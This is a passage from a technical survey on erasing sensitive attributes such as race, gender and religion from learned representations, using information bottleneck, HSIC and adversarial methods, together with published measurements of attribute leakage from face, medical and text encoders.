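A linear rule can sometimes tell two groups apart even when their averages are equal. Suppose a linear score is 0 for everyone in the first group, while in the second it is −1 for 90% of people and 9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression on this score cannot achieve a lower log-loss than guessing. But if the groups are equally large, a rule that picks the second group whenever the score is below −0.5 is right 95% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal.

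A nonlinear reader can do better still. Suppose one group lies at the points (1,0) and (−1,0) and the other at (0,1) and (0,−1). Both averages are (0,0), so LEACE changes nothing, but checking which coordinate is zero identifies the group every time. Linear erasure would be enough if the representation and S were jointly Gaussian, because zero covariance would then guarantee independence, but it doesn't guarantee independence for neural network representations.

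Linear erasure can be extended by computing nonlinear features of the representation and applying the erasure to those. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against readers that are linear in the chosen features. A reader that combines those features nonlinearly may still recover S.

### Perfect erasure functions

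Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, looked for edits that protect S from every reader and still keep H(X|S) bits. They assume that:

- the edit has access to S only through X;
- the original and edited representations have finitely many possible values, and so does S;
- no representation occurs in more than one group;
- there are more possible representations than groups.

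Under the third assumption, S is a function of X, so I(X;S) = H(S). If the edit reaches the limit, removing a feature with two equally common values therefore loses exactly 1 bit of information.

Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate how often each representation occurs within each group.
2. If the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order, match each group's representations one to one with a shared set of codes, so that each code is equally likely in every group.
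3. Otherwise, choose a shared distribution Q over the codes and assign codes at random, so that every group ends up with the distribution Q.

Leakage is zero either way, because the codes have the same distribution in every group. When the second step applies, the edit also reaches the limit, because someone who knows the group can reverse the matching.

In case A of the three-bit example, all inputs are equally likely, so any matching between the two groups is allowed. Pairing inputs with the same Y and N gives the useful code (Y, N), while pairing inputs with opposite values of Y gives the useless one. In case B, the common inputs in one group have Y = 0 and the common inputs in the other have Y = 1. The probabilities match only if the common inputs in both groups share codes, so the encoder must output Y xor S.

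When the lists of probabilities differ, the third step is to look for random assignments that keep as much information as possible. For a given Q, this means finding a **minimum entropy coupling**, the joint distribution of representations and codes with the lowest entropy. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but a greedy method comes within 0.53 bits of it. To choose Q, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues try each group's own distribution and a candidate from Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate.

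They say the limit is out of reach in this situation, which is true for deterministic edits, but a random edit can reach it if it uses enough codes. Suppose two equally large groups each have two representations, with probabilities of 50% and 50% in the first group and 70% and 30% in the second. Using the first group's distribution as Q keeps 0.70 bits. A random edit can instead use three codes with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. In the first group, it gives one representation the first code and splits the other between the second and third. In the second group, it splits the 70% representation between the first and second codes and gives the 30% representation the third. Each code is equally common in both groups, so the codes reveal nothing about the group. Someone who knows the group can recover the representation from the code, so the edit keeps the full H(X|S) = 0.94 bits.

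On synthetic data with matching probabilities, the algorithm reached the limit. Linear methods kept more information about X but leaked S, while earlier nonlinear methods leaked little of S but lost much of the information about X.

The team then removed religion from representations of online comments. They call these GPT-4 representations, but the vectors came from text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns a text into 3,072 numbers. The edited vectors leaked less about religion than those from the alternative methods, and a neural network could reconstruct the originals from them about as well as from the output of other nonlinear methods. Toxicity predictions made from the edited vectors depended less on religion and were only slightly less accurate.

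These results are weaker than the word "perfect" suggests. The researchers measured leakage with a probe and had to estimate each group's distribution from a finite sample of comments. The proof applies to the exact distributions, so it doesn't guarantee zero leakage for comments outside the sample.

### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) described nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. Its method learns a projection that makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible.

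Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, measures the statistical dependence between Z and S with the **Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion** (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of Z and smooth functions of S. For a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if Z and S are independent. Obliviator trains an encoder to lower HSIC while keeping Z dependent on X and on any available task labels. It then rearranges the resulting features to make the useful information easier to preserve, and repeats both steps.

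The researchers tested Obliviator on three datasets. One contains short biographies labelled with profession and gender, and the other two contain social media posts labelled with race, which the datasets' creators inferred from dialect. On BERT representations fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier methods still left a nonlinear probe 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator brought the strongest of several nonlinear probes close to chance.

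How much task accuracy fell depended on the model. When given profession labels, Obliviator removed gender from the representations of DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger language model, with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off may reflect what a particular model has learned instead of a real link between gender and profession. The comparison shows that BERT's losses were not inevitable for this dataset. But if profession and gender are correlated in the data, no model's representation can predict profession perfectly without leaking some information about gender.

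They also varied that correlation in the social media data, and erasure did more damage when race was more closely related to sentiment in the sample. They attribute this to biased estimates of dependence, but the stronger correlation would increase the damage even if every estimate were exact.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), comes closest to the privacy funnel. If Z is independent of S, the earlier equations give

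I(X;Z) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S),

so keeping as much information as possible means making X as easy as possible to reconstruct from Z and S together. They train an encoder to compute Z from X, and a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and the true value of S. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a weight times the HSIC between Z and S. Because the decoder receives S separately, the encoder has no need to include it.

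They prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together reach the H(X|S) limit. The proof assumes that X is made from S and a factor U that is independent of S. U need not contain everything worth keeping, since case B satisfies the assumption with U = (N, Y xor S). The theorem therefore guarantees how many bits are kept, but not that they help with the task.

In practice, a lot of useful information survived. The table gives approximate accuracies in percent on the biographies, which cover 28 professions. The ranges for Obliviator include versions trained with and without profession labels. Simai and colleagues used no profession labels.

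| Source of representations | Gender | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

The researchers regard 56% as roughly chance for gender, so some information about it clearly remained in the LLaMA representations. They also note that their guarantee describes an ideal encoder, which training may not reach. For real representations, the evidence of removal comes from probes and from dependence tests on finite samples, so a stronger probe might recover more.

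Their loss does not reward keeping profession readable, so an encoder that scrambled it with gender, like the useless code in case A, could in theory score just as well. Presumably it is easier for training to produce an encoder that leaves most of the original vector's structure in place than one that scrambles it. *MANCE* (2026) is designed to preserve that structure, and restricts the edits of other erasure methods so that the results still resemble natural representations.

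Even after erasure, anyone who has Simai and colleagues' decoder, the edited vector, and a person's gender from another source can approximately rebuild the original representation.

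## Keeping only the task while excluding a named feature

A developer who knows the task can drop the requirement to keep everything else. Adding a penalty on the sensitive feature S to the information bottleneck gives the objective

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − λ I(Z;S).

Here β is the price of each bit that the representation Z keeps about the input X, and λ is an extra price for each bit about S. (In the original bottleneck, β multiplied the reward for predicting the label Y instead.)

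In the three-bit example, the input consists of Y, S and the wallpaper N. The objective rewards the encoder only for keeping information about Y, through I(Z;Y). The compression term removes the wallpaper. The penalty on S gives no reason to remove it, because a code that copies Y and N leaks no more about S than a code that copies Y alone. Compression also removes disguised copies of S, such as the bit that marks whether S and N differ. In case A, where the three bits are independent, that bit adds nothing to the penalty on S, but it adds β to the compression penalty and carries no information about Y, so the best encoder leaves it out.

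In case B, where S equals Y 90% of the time, compression is not enough. Copying Y leaks 0.531 bits about S, and only the third term discourages that. If the developer insists on zero leakage, the most information a code can carry about Y is 0.2 bits. The code that achieves this has three values:

- "Y is 0", which the encoder outputs whenever Y = 0 and S = 1, and one time in nine when both are 0;
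- "Y is 1", which it outputs whenever Y = 1 and S = 0, and one time in nine when both are 1;
- "undecided", which it outputs otherwise.

Among inputs with S = 1, 10% have Y = 0, and all of those get the value "Y is 0". Among inputs with S = 0, 90% have Y = 0, and a ninth of those get the same value, which is again 10% of the group. The same holds for "Y is 1" with the groups reversed. In both groups, the three values therefore have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so Z is independent of S. A definite value is always right and gives 1 bit about Y, while "undecided" leaves Y at 50–50, so Z gives 0.2 bits about Y on average.

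No code can do better. A value that determines that Y is 0 must be equally common in both groups, and only 10% of the group with S = 1 has Y = 0, so such values can cover at most 10% of inputs. The same limit applies to values that determine that Y is 1. Values that only make one outcome of Y more likely don't help, because the encoder could split each of them into values that determine Y and values that leave it at 50–50, without losing information or adding leakage.

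Someone who guesses Y from this code is right 60% of the time, the same as with the earlier noisy copy of Y. But the noisy copy carries only 0.03 bits, because it doesn't show which answers are reliable.

### Side information

The three-term objective began as a tool for data analysis, with no secret to protect. In 2002, Chechik and Tishby, in *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*, argued that it is often easier to specify what is irrelevant than what is relevant. For example, a researcher looking for signs of disease in gene activity will also find patterns that occur in healthy people, and data from healthy people can show which patterns to ignore. Chechik and Tishby minimised

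I(X;Z) − β [I(Z;Y) − γ I(Z;S)],

where S is the irrelevant variable and γ sets how strongly to avoid it. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary bottleneck. The condition that the best encoder must satisfy gains a second divergence:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β {D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] − γ D[p(s|x) ‖ p(s|z)]}).

Because of the minus sign before γ, inputs tend to share a code when they have similar label probabilities but different probabilities for S. This mixes different values of S within each code, whereas the ordinary bottleneck groups inputs without using S.

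Chechik and Tishby tested the method on messages from two online discussion groups, one about IBM-compatible computers and one about Macintosh hardware. The side information was messages from four science groups. The method sorted the 2,000 most frequent words into clusters that were informative about the hardware messages but not about the science messages. They then used the best clusters to divide the hardware messages into two sets. The division matched the true groups about 63% of the time, compared with 55% without side information. This gain is modest, and the test did not measure whether anyone could still recover the excluded structure. A follow-up, *Sufficient Dimensionality Reduction with Irrelevance Statistics*, extended the approach from clustering to feature extraction.

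### Conditioning on S instead of penalising it

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, changed the reward instead of adding a penalty. Their **conditional fairness bottleneck** minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y|S),

with β once more multiplying the reward. The encoder earns credit only for what Z adds about the label for someone who already knows S. Copying S therefore earns nothing, however well S predicts Y, and still costs as much as any other information about the input.

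The relation to a penalty follows from splitting the information that Z has about Y and S together in two ways:

I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;Y) − I(Z;S) + I(Z;S|Y).

Conditioning thus works like a penalty on leakage with a fixed weight of 1, plus a reward for the information Z gives about S when Y is already known. Case B shows the effect of that reward. The table gives values in bits for four codes.

| Code | I(X;Z) | I(Z;S) | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;Y given S) |
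|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Y xor S | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Three-valued code | 0.469 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.469 |

The conditional bottleneck scores the three-valued code above a copy of Y at every β, because both earn the same reward and the three-valued code has a smaller penalty. With the three-term objective, the developer has to find a suitable λ. When β is 0.1 in that objective, a copy of Y scores higher than the three-valued code until λ exceeds about 1.4.

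However, the conditional bottleneck gives the three-valued code the same score as Y xor S, which is useless for the task without S. The three-term objective always gives Y xor S a score 0.2 lower than the three-valued code's.

Conditioning doesn't guarantee low leakage either. Suppose the input is only Y, which has the same correlation with S as before. Copying Y then scores higher than a constant code once β exceeds 2.13, and the copy leaks 0.531 bits about S. The objective doesn't reward this leak, but an encoder that keeps Y can't avoid it.

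### Training against an adversary

As with infomax, developers have to train on substitutes for these information terms. One approach uses an **adversary**, a network that tries to predict S from Z. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, describe it as a game between three networks:

1. The encoder turns an image into Z.
2. A predictor learns to estimate the task label from Z.
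3. The adversary learns to estimate S from Z.
4. The encoder changes its weights to help the predictor and hinder the adversary.

The adversary is a probe that keeps learning while the encoder changes. As with any probe, H(S) minus its log-loss is a lower bound on leakage. The encoder learns to lower this bound, which does not necessarily reduce the leakage itself. For example, an encoder trained against logistic regression could output a random bit N and S xor N. It would appear to leak nothing, because only a nonlinear probe can recover S from that pair. Roy and Boddeti therefore call the training adversary a proxy for the unknown real one and evaluate a finished encoder by training a new adversary on it.

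A powerful adversary can also mislead the developer if its training lags behind the encoder's. In the usual version, the encoder is trained to lower the probability that the adversary gives to the true value of S. If S has two values and the adversary always gives the true one a probability near zero, the encoder scores extremely well, yet anyone can recover S exactly by reversing the adversary's answers. The adversary may then learn to reverse them, and the encoder may change the code again. Roy and Boddeti cite analyses of similar games in which training both sides at once failed to converge without extra terms in the objective.

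Their remedy is to train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction. When the adversary is optimal for the current encoder, this is equivalent on average to maximising the adversary's log-loss. When it is not optimal, the two can differ, because the entropy objective does not reward the encoder for causing confident errors. Maximising entropy does not help if the adversary is too simple to find S.

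### Training with variational bounds

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues train without an adversary. Their network is like the variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues, except that the decoder receives the true value of S along with Z. The loss still combines a penalty, an upper bound on I(X;Z), with the decoder's log-loss, which now gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y|S).

Either bound can be loose. The penalty compares the codes with a standard Gaussian, so it can fall without loss of information. Suppose the earlier code with values close to +2 or −2 marks S instead of the label. Halving every value lowers the penalty from 3.34 bits to 2.05, but S can be recovered from the code exactly as well as before. The other bound depends on how well the decoder uses S. If the decoder doesn't use S at all, training reduces to the ordinary bottleneck, which rewards the encoder for including S wherever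 S helps to predict the label.

Some methods also train a decoder to reconstruct the input, which trains the encoder to keep far more information than the task needs. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that if the decoder doesn't receive S, Z has to contain whatever information about S the reconstruction requires. In the three-bit example, Z has to contain S itself.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compared methods on the records of 6,172 US criminal defendants, where S was whether the person was African American. Always guessing the more common answer was right 51% of the time. Two earlier variational methods, which reconstruct the input, seemed to hide S when tested with logistic regression, which predicted it with at most 62% accuracy. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted S with 96% to 100% accuracy. The researchers suggest this is because those methods'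 encoders take S as an input, so the representation Z can contain information about S that the rest of the record lacks. With their own reconstruction method, whose encoder doesn't receive S, the random forest's accuracy was only 52% to 56%.

The same contrast appeared when the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The table compares one setting of the conditional bottleneck with an older method for learning fair representations, and gives accuracy in percent.

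| Method | Reader | Reoffending | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | Logistic regression | 64 | 51 |
| Older method | Random forest | 67 | 99 |
| Conditional bottleneck | Logistic regression | 63 | 59 |
| Conditional bottleneck | Random forest | 58 | 52 |

A developer who tested only with logistic regression would have chosen the older method, even though, by Fano's inequality, its codes carry at least 0.92 bits of information about S, out of a possible 1. The conditional bottleneck's codes also leak some information about S, since 59% accuracy is above chance, and a stronger classifier might recover more.

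Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much compression and conditioning each contribute in *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck*. Their method, FairMIB, makes predictions about people in a network, such as social media users. It encodes three views of the network: each person's attributes, the links between people, and attributes spread along those links. It compresses each view, gives S to the decoder, and aligns the views with InfoNCE.

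The researchers removed one component at a time and measured how much the rate of positive predictions differed between groups. Without conditioning, the gap grew by more than 30% on a dataset of bail decisions. Without compression, it nearly quadrupled on one social network, and the predictions became less accurate.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of conditioning. The full model's gap on the bail data was 1.23 percentage points, so a 30% increase adds about 0.4 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.49 points across five runs. On the social network, the gap rose from 0.69 points by about 2 points, which is stronger evidence for compression. Removing the InfoNCE term also made the gap larger, although the term rewards whatever the views share and so might be expected to bring S back. But the gap describes the model's predictions, and a representation can reveal S completely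 even when the predictions are equally favourable to both groups.

### Zero leakage with a limit on size

In August 2026, Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, replaced the penalties with fixed limits:

maximise I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R and I(Z;S) = 0.

The developer no longer has to search for a λ large enough to eliminate leakage. A constant code always satisfies both limits, so it matters whether any useful code does. One exists exactly when the developer can assign a weight v(x) to each possible input so that

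Σₓ p(s|x) v(x) = 0 for every s, but Σₓ p(y|x) v(x) ≠ 0 for some y.

In matrix terms, some vector of weights on the inputs must lie in the null space of p(s|x) but outside the null space of p(y|x). The encoder can then use these weights to bias a coin toss, as in the proof by Calmon and colleagues, so that the result reveals something about Y but nothing about S. In case B, the developer can give positive weights to inputs with Y = 1 and negative weights to inputs with Y = 0, so that the weights cancel within each group of S.

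Conversely, any code independent of S changes the input probabilities only in ways that don't affect S. If none of those changes affect Y either, the code is useless for the task. Zhong and colleagues give a stricter condition for useful codes to exist, which is that v must be perpendicular to every set of weights that doesn't affect Y. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since their own test example doesn't meet it and still has useful codes.

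Independence from S is a linear condition on the encoder's probabilities, so linear programming can find the best code when there is no limit on I(X;Z). In case B, the limit matters only if R is below 0.469 bits, the amount of information the three-valued code keeps about the input. Below that, the problem is no longer linear or convex. The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues alternates between updating the overall probability of each code and updating the encoder, while penalising violations of independence.

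They prove that the algorithm converges to a single point that approximately satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution. That point may not be the best encoder, and the algorithm guarantees independence only within a tolerance that depends on its settings. The proof also assumes that every encoder probability stays above some positive number. The three-valued code violates this assumption because it never outputs "Y is 1" when Y is 0.

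In their test, the input had four possible values, and measured leakage about S was zero to numerical precision. Ordinary bottleneck codes mostly leaked about as many bits about S as they carried about Y. Excluding S removed little information about Y, but the input held little to begin with. Given the probabilities they used, the full input holds only 0.05 bits about Y, and a code independent of S can keep 0.04 of them. The method also requires the probabilities of every combination of input, label and S, which no one has for photographs.

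An encoder with zero leakage can keep nothing about the task if the matrix p(s|x) is invertible, as it is in case B when the input is only Y. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) therefore allow a small leak in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*. With a limit of 0.1 bits, an encoder for that input could keep 0.19 bits about the task by outputting Y 19% of the time and a blank otherwise. Their general upper bound for zero leakage confirms the 0.2 bits found for the full input in case B.

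A limit on average leakage can still expose a few people completely. If S is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a limit of 0.01 bits allows a code to reveal S with certainty for 1% of people. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) instead requires the probabilities of S to stay close to their usual values for every possible value of Z. When the permitted difference is small, the paper approximates the best encoder from the singular vectors of a matrix. But the task information shrinks with the square of the permitted difference, so halving the difference leaves about a quarter of the information.

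### S must have a name and labels

All these methods require the developer to name S and obtain data about it. Training an adversary, or a decoder that receives S, requires examples with known values of S. The perfect privacy algorithm requires the joint probabilities. Chechik and Tishby's method requires a second dataset in which the irrelevant structure appears. Roy and Boddeti's entropy loss lets the encoder also learn from images without labels for S, but the adversary still needs labelled ones. For example, a developer who wanted to hide race would first have to collect or infer people's race.

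Only the compression term helps suppress a feature nobody has named, and it can't remove what the task label reveals. Excluding one feature may also expose another, as in the "whack-a-mole" effect that Stadler and colleagues found.

Wrong labels weaken the exclusion further. Suppose S is a fair bit and 10% of its recorded values are wrong. A code that copies the true S shares only 0.531 bits with the recorded values, so a penalty based on the recorded values counts only about half the leak. If a decoder receives the recorded value and must reconstruct an input that shows the true one, training will reward the encoder for including S in the code, because this supplies the missing 0.469 bits.

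## Sensitive attributes measured in trained image and text encoders

Race survives cropping, blurring and most changes of colour, so a contrastive encoder should keep it. An encoder trained to predict gender is less likely to keep it if race and gender are almost unrelated in the training photographs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning* (He and Zhang, 2021) compared the two kinds of training on the same faces and found the expected difference. An attacker who saw only the contrastive encoder's output could infer a person's race with 70.1% accuracy. With the gender-trained encoder, accuracy was 42.2%, barely above the 42.1% from always guessing the most common group.

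The division is less clear in other measurements. Another supervised gender classifier revealed race on the same collection of faces, and encoders trained in several ways revealed sensitive attributes in tests from 2025 and 2026.

### Contrastive and supervised encoders on the same photographs

The faces came from UTKFace, a collection of over 23,000 photographs labelled with age, gender and race, which Song and Shmatikov had also used. He and Zhang divided it into quarters. Their main comparison used ResNet-18, a common image network, and had five steps:

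1. Train one network with SimCLR, first on 100,000 unlabelled photographs from a different collection, STL10, and then on a quarter of the faces without their labels.
2. Train a second network of the same design to predict gender from the same quarter, starting from random weights.
3. Discard the layers after the encoder, so that each network turns a face into 512 numbers.
4. Train an attacker, a small neural network, to predict race from those numbers, using the faces that the encoder trained on.
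5. Test the attacker on a different quarter of the faces.

The two encoders were almost equally useful for the task. A linear classifier on the contrastive encoder predicted gender with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the supervised network.

Contrastive encoders also leaked more than supervised ones on three sets of scene photographs. The task was to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and the attacker tried to identify the type of scene from 20, 50 or 100 possibilities. Attackers could also identify scene types from the supervised encoders, but less accurately. In most cases, an attacker with a tenth of the training examples still did better against a contrastive encoder than an attacker with all of them did against a supervised one.

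The ranking was reversed for **membership inference**, in which the attacker tries to tell whether a particular photograph was in the training set. On CIFAR-100, one attack succeeded 93.1% of the time against a supervised network and 62.5% of the time against a contrastive one, where guessing gives 50%. He and Zhang attribute the difference to overfitting. The supervised network was 67.8 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, compared with 24.9 points for the contrastive network. SimCLR trains its encoder only on altered views of the photographs, and uses the originals and their labels only to train the final layer. Switching to contrastive training may therefore make it harder to tell whether someone's photograph was in the training set, while exposing more about the person in any photograph the encoder processes.

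Their remedy, Talos, adds an adversary to SimCLR. The encoder minimises

contrastive loss − λ × adversary's loss,

where the adversary tries to predict the sensitive feature S. This is roughly a privacy funnel, with the contrastive loss in place of I(X;Z). The adversary reads the encoder's output, which the developer keeps, instead of the projection head's. Training alternates between improving the adversary and improving the encoder.

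The Talos defence lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 70.1% to 60.2%, removing roughly a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing, and left gender accuracy about the same. An earlier defence, Olympus, reduced attribute inference further but made task predictions worse on several datasets and made membership inference easier.

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), a later study of speech, found that similar remedies reduced performance more. It tried to remove demographic information from self-supervised voice representations. Age and accent were hard to erase with an adversary, apparently because the encoder represents them nonlinearly. A bottleneck layer removed demographic information but also made the representations substantially worse for verifying speakers. Vocal cues to gender, such as pitch, also distinguish one speaker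 from another.

### Suppression in supervised encoders

Song and Shmatikov measured leakage from supervised networks on seven datasets, with and without suppression. One suppression method trained the encoder against an adversary, and the other used the three-term objective, which penalises information about both the input and S. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, in percent, at predicting S from the last layer before the output.

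| Dataset and task | Hidden feature | Guessing | No suppression | Adversary | Three-term objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: mortality risk | Age range | 16.00 | 32.52 | 32.00 | 26.60 |
| UTKFace: gender | Race | 42.52 | 62.18 | 53.28 | 53.30 |
| FaceScrub: gender | Identity | 1.42 | 33.65 | 30.23 | 10.61 |
| Places365: indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.37 | 31.03 | 12.56 | 2.29 |
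| Twitter: author's age | Author | 6.93 | 38.46 | 34.27 | – |
| Yelp: review score | Author | 15.88 | 33.09 | 27.32 | – |
| PIPA: identity | Two heads from one photograph | 68.50 | 87.95 | 69.96 | 82.02 |

Without suppression, the hidden feature could be predicted from every network with accuracy well above chance, though most of these features have almost no statistical relation to the task.

The three-term objective removed almost all of the attacker's advantage on scene types and about 70% on FaceScrub identities, but only 45% on race, the same as the adversary did. The number of bits needed to encode each feature may explain the difference. Naming one of FaceScrub's 500 people with certainty takes up to 9 bits, while naming one of four races takes at most 2. If compression keeps only a few bits beyond what the task needs, most identities would therefore be unrecoverable, but race could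 still be recovered.

The effect of changing the objective's weights also suggests that compression caused much of the reduction in leakage. Raising β, the penalty on information about the input, reduced leakage, although it sometimes prevented the network from learning its task. Raising λ, the penalty on information about S, did not reduce leakage on the health records or either set of faces, and the network stopped learning its task. Song and Shmatikov trained this objective with a decoder that reconstructs the input, and λ also sets the weight of that reconstruction. They suggest that reconstruction came to dominate training, so the representation kept information about the input. These results are evidence against one way of training the three-term objective, and a method without reconstruction might do better.

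Increasing the adversary's weight did not reliably reduce leakage either. On FaceScrub and Twitter, it hurt task performance while leakage fell slightly or not at all. On UTKFace and Yelp, it increased leakage.

Suppression reduced accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. With the three-term objective, gender accuracy on FaceScrub fell from 98.77% to 97.66%. On PIPA, where the task is to recognise people from their heads, accuracy fell from 77.34% to 29.64%, yet an attacker could still tell whether two heads came from the same photograph 82.02% of the time. Heads from the same photograph share lighting and background, and the encoder evidently lost more information about the person than about the setting.

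Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. An attacker could infer race from these networks with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, close to the 62.18% for a network trained on all races. When S never varies in the training data, I(Z;S) is zero on that data for every encoder, so exclusion by penalizing I(Z;S) has no effect and only compression could help.

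These features seem to form early. Within the first stages of training, a network trained to predict gender and another trained to predict race developed very similar features in their lower layers. When the researchers applied a strong adversary to the first layer of the FaceScrub classifier, gender accuracy fell by 45 points, to about the level of guessing. The same adversary reduced accuracy by less than one point when applied to either of the last two layers, but earlier layers still provided a good starting point for an identity classifier. An attacker could also partly recover suppressed features from the protected representations.

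### Two gender classifiers, two answers about race

On UTKFace, one supervised gender classifier clearly revealed race and the other seemed not to, but the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Song and Shmatikov | He and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers | ResNet-18 |
| Image size in pixels | 50 × 50 | 96 × 96 |
| Layer the attacker reads | Last fully connected layer, 64 numbers | Output before the classifier, 512 numbers |
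| Share of faces used for training | 80% | 25% |
| Passes through the training data | 30 | 100 |
| Gender accuracy | 90.38% | 87.5% |
| Race accuracy (guessing) | 62.18% (42.52%) | 42.2% (42.1%) |

Neither team varied these settings one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. The same kind of attacker easily inferred race from the contrastive version of ResNet-18, so the attacker in the second experiment was not simply too weak. Layer size is not an obvious explanation either, since 512 numbers can hold more information about race than 64.

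Overfitting seems more likely. ResNet-18 is a much larger network, and it was trained for over three times as many epochs on less than a third as many faces. A network that has fitted its training labels almost perfectly can give all the training faces of one gender nearly the same representation. He and Zhang plotted the representations of 200 faces, and men and women fell into separate regions, while faces of different races were close together.

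If that is the cause, 42.2% may understate the leakage, because the attacker learned only from faces that the encoder had already fitted. New faces may produce more varied representations, and an attacker trained on those representations might be able to infer race. Together, the two studies show that a gender classifier can reveal race or appear to hide it, depending on choices unrelated to race.

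### Medical image encoders in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements mostly concern **foundation models**, which a developer trains once on a large dataset and others then reuse. Many of these measurements come from medicine, where hospitals record patients' age, sex and race.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested three image encoders on chest X-rays from 15,000 patients. BiomedCLIP learned to match biomedical figures to their captions through a contrastive loss. DINOv2 and RAD-DINO learned without labels or captions by **self-distillation**, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing average of its own earlier versions. The table gives each linear probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

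| Encoder | Training images | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical figures | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | Natural images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

RAD-DINO's training images included the collection used for the test, so its figures may be higher than they would be at a new hospital. DINOv2 was trained on natural images to produce general-purpose visual features, and these still separated X-rays of men and women almost perfectly.

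The choice of probe affects whether race can be detected. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several encoders trained on pairs of images and text. Sex and age could be predicted from all of them. For race, a method that copies the label of the most similar images did little better than chance on almost every encoder, and linear probes failed on some, but a small neural network could still predict it.

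As with the face templates, a neural network could still recover sensitive attributes after linear erasure. After Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to RAD-DINO, the AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683 with a linear probe but only to 0.994 with a neural network. For race, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.804 to 0.666. Erasure also affected disease classification. Before erasure, a classifier using BiomedCLIP wrongly labeled sick patients under 40 as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. Erasure cut that gap to 5.4 points, so the classifier had apparently been using information about age.

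Erasure had almost no effect on membership inference, which supports He and Zhang's finding that the two risks can change independently. The classifier on top of the encoder mattered more. With RAD-DINO, the AUROC for membership inference was 0.694 for a linear classifier and 0.907 for a neural network trained for 30 passes through the data, though both had similar accuracy on disease. Stopping the neural network's training after five passes lowered its AUROC to 0.694.

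In the largest survey, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) passed 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients through a frozen foundation model. They trained classifiers on its outputs to predict patient demographics, separately for each of 25 organs. The average AUROC was 0.828 for sex (excluding organs such as the ovary and prostate), 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for self-reported race.

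The results behind these averages vary widely by tissue. The AUROC for sex was 0.970 in the stomach but 0.594 in the pancreas, and the AUROC for race ranged from 0.526 in the pancreas to 0.793 in skin. Some of the signal could come from differences in which diseases each group is tested for. When the researchers trained on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, race could still be predicted from skin tissue, with an AUROC of 0.728. They caution that the remaining signal may come from the tissue, from how clinicians selected or processed the samples, or from both.

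An encoder trained with labels can reveal just as much when its labels determine the sensitive feature. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) describes an encoder that recognises a patient's eye from a photograph of the retina. A patient's identity determines their ethnicity, so, as with the face templates, an encoder that preserves identity must keep some information about ethnicity. A linear probe on the encoder's output predicted which of four ethnic groups the patient belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.933. The paper describes the encoder's power to predict demographic variables as limited, which hardly fits this result.

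### Text encoders

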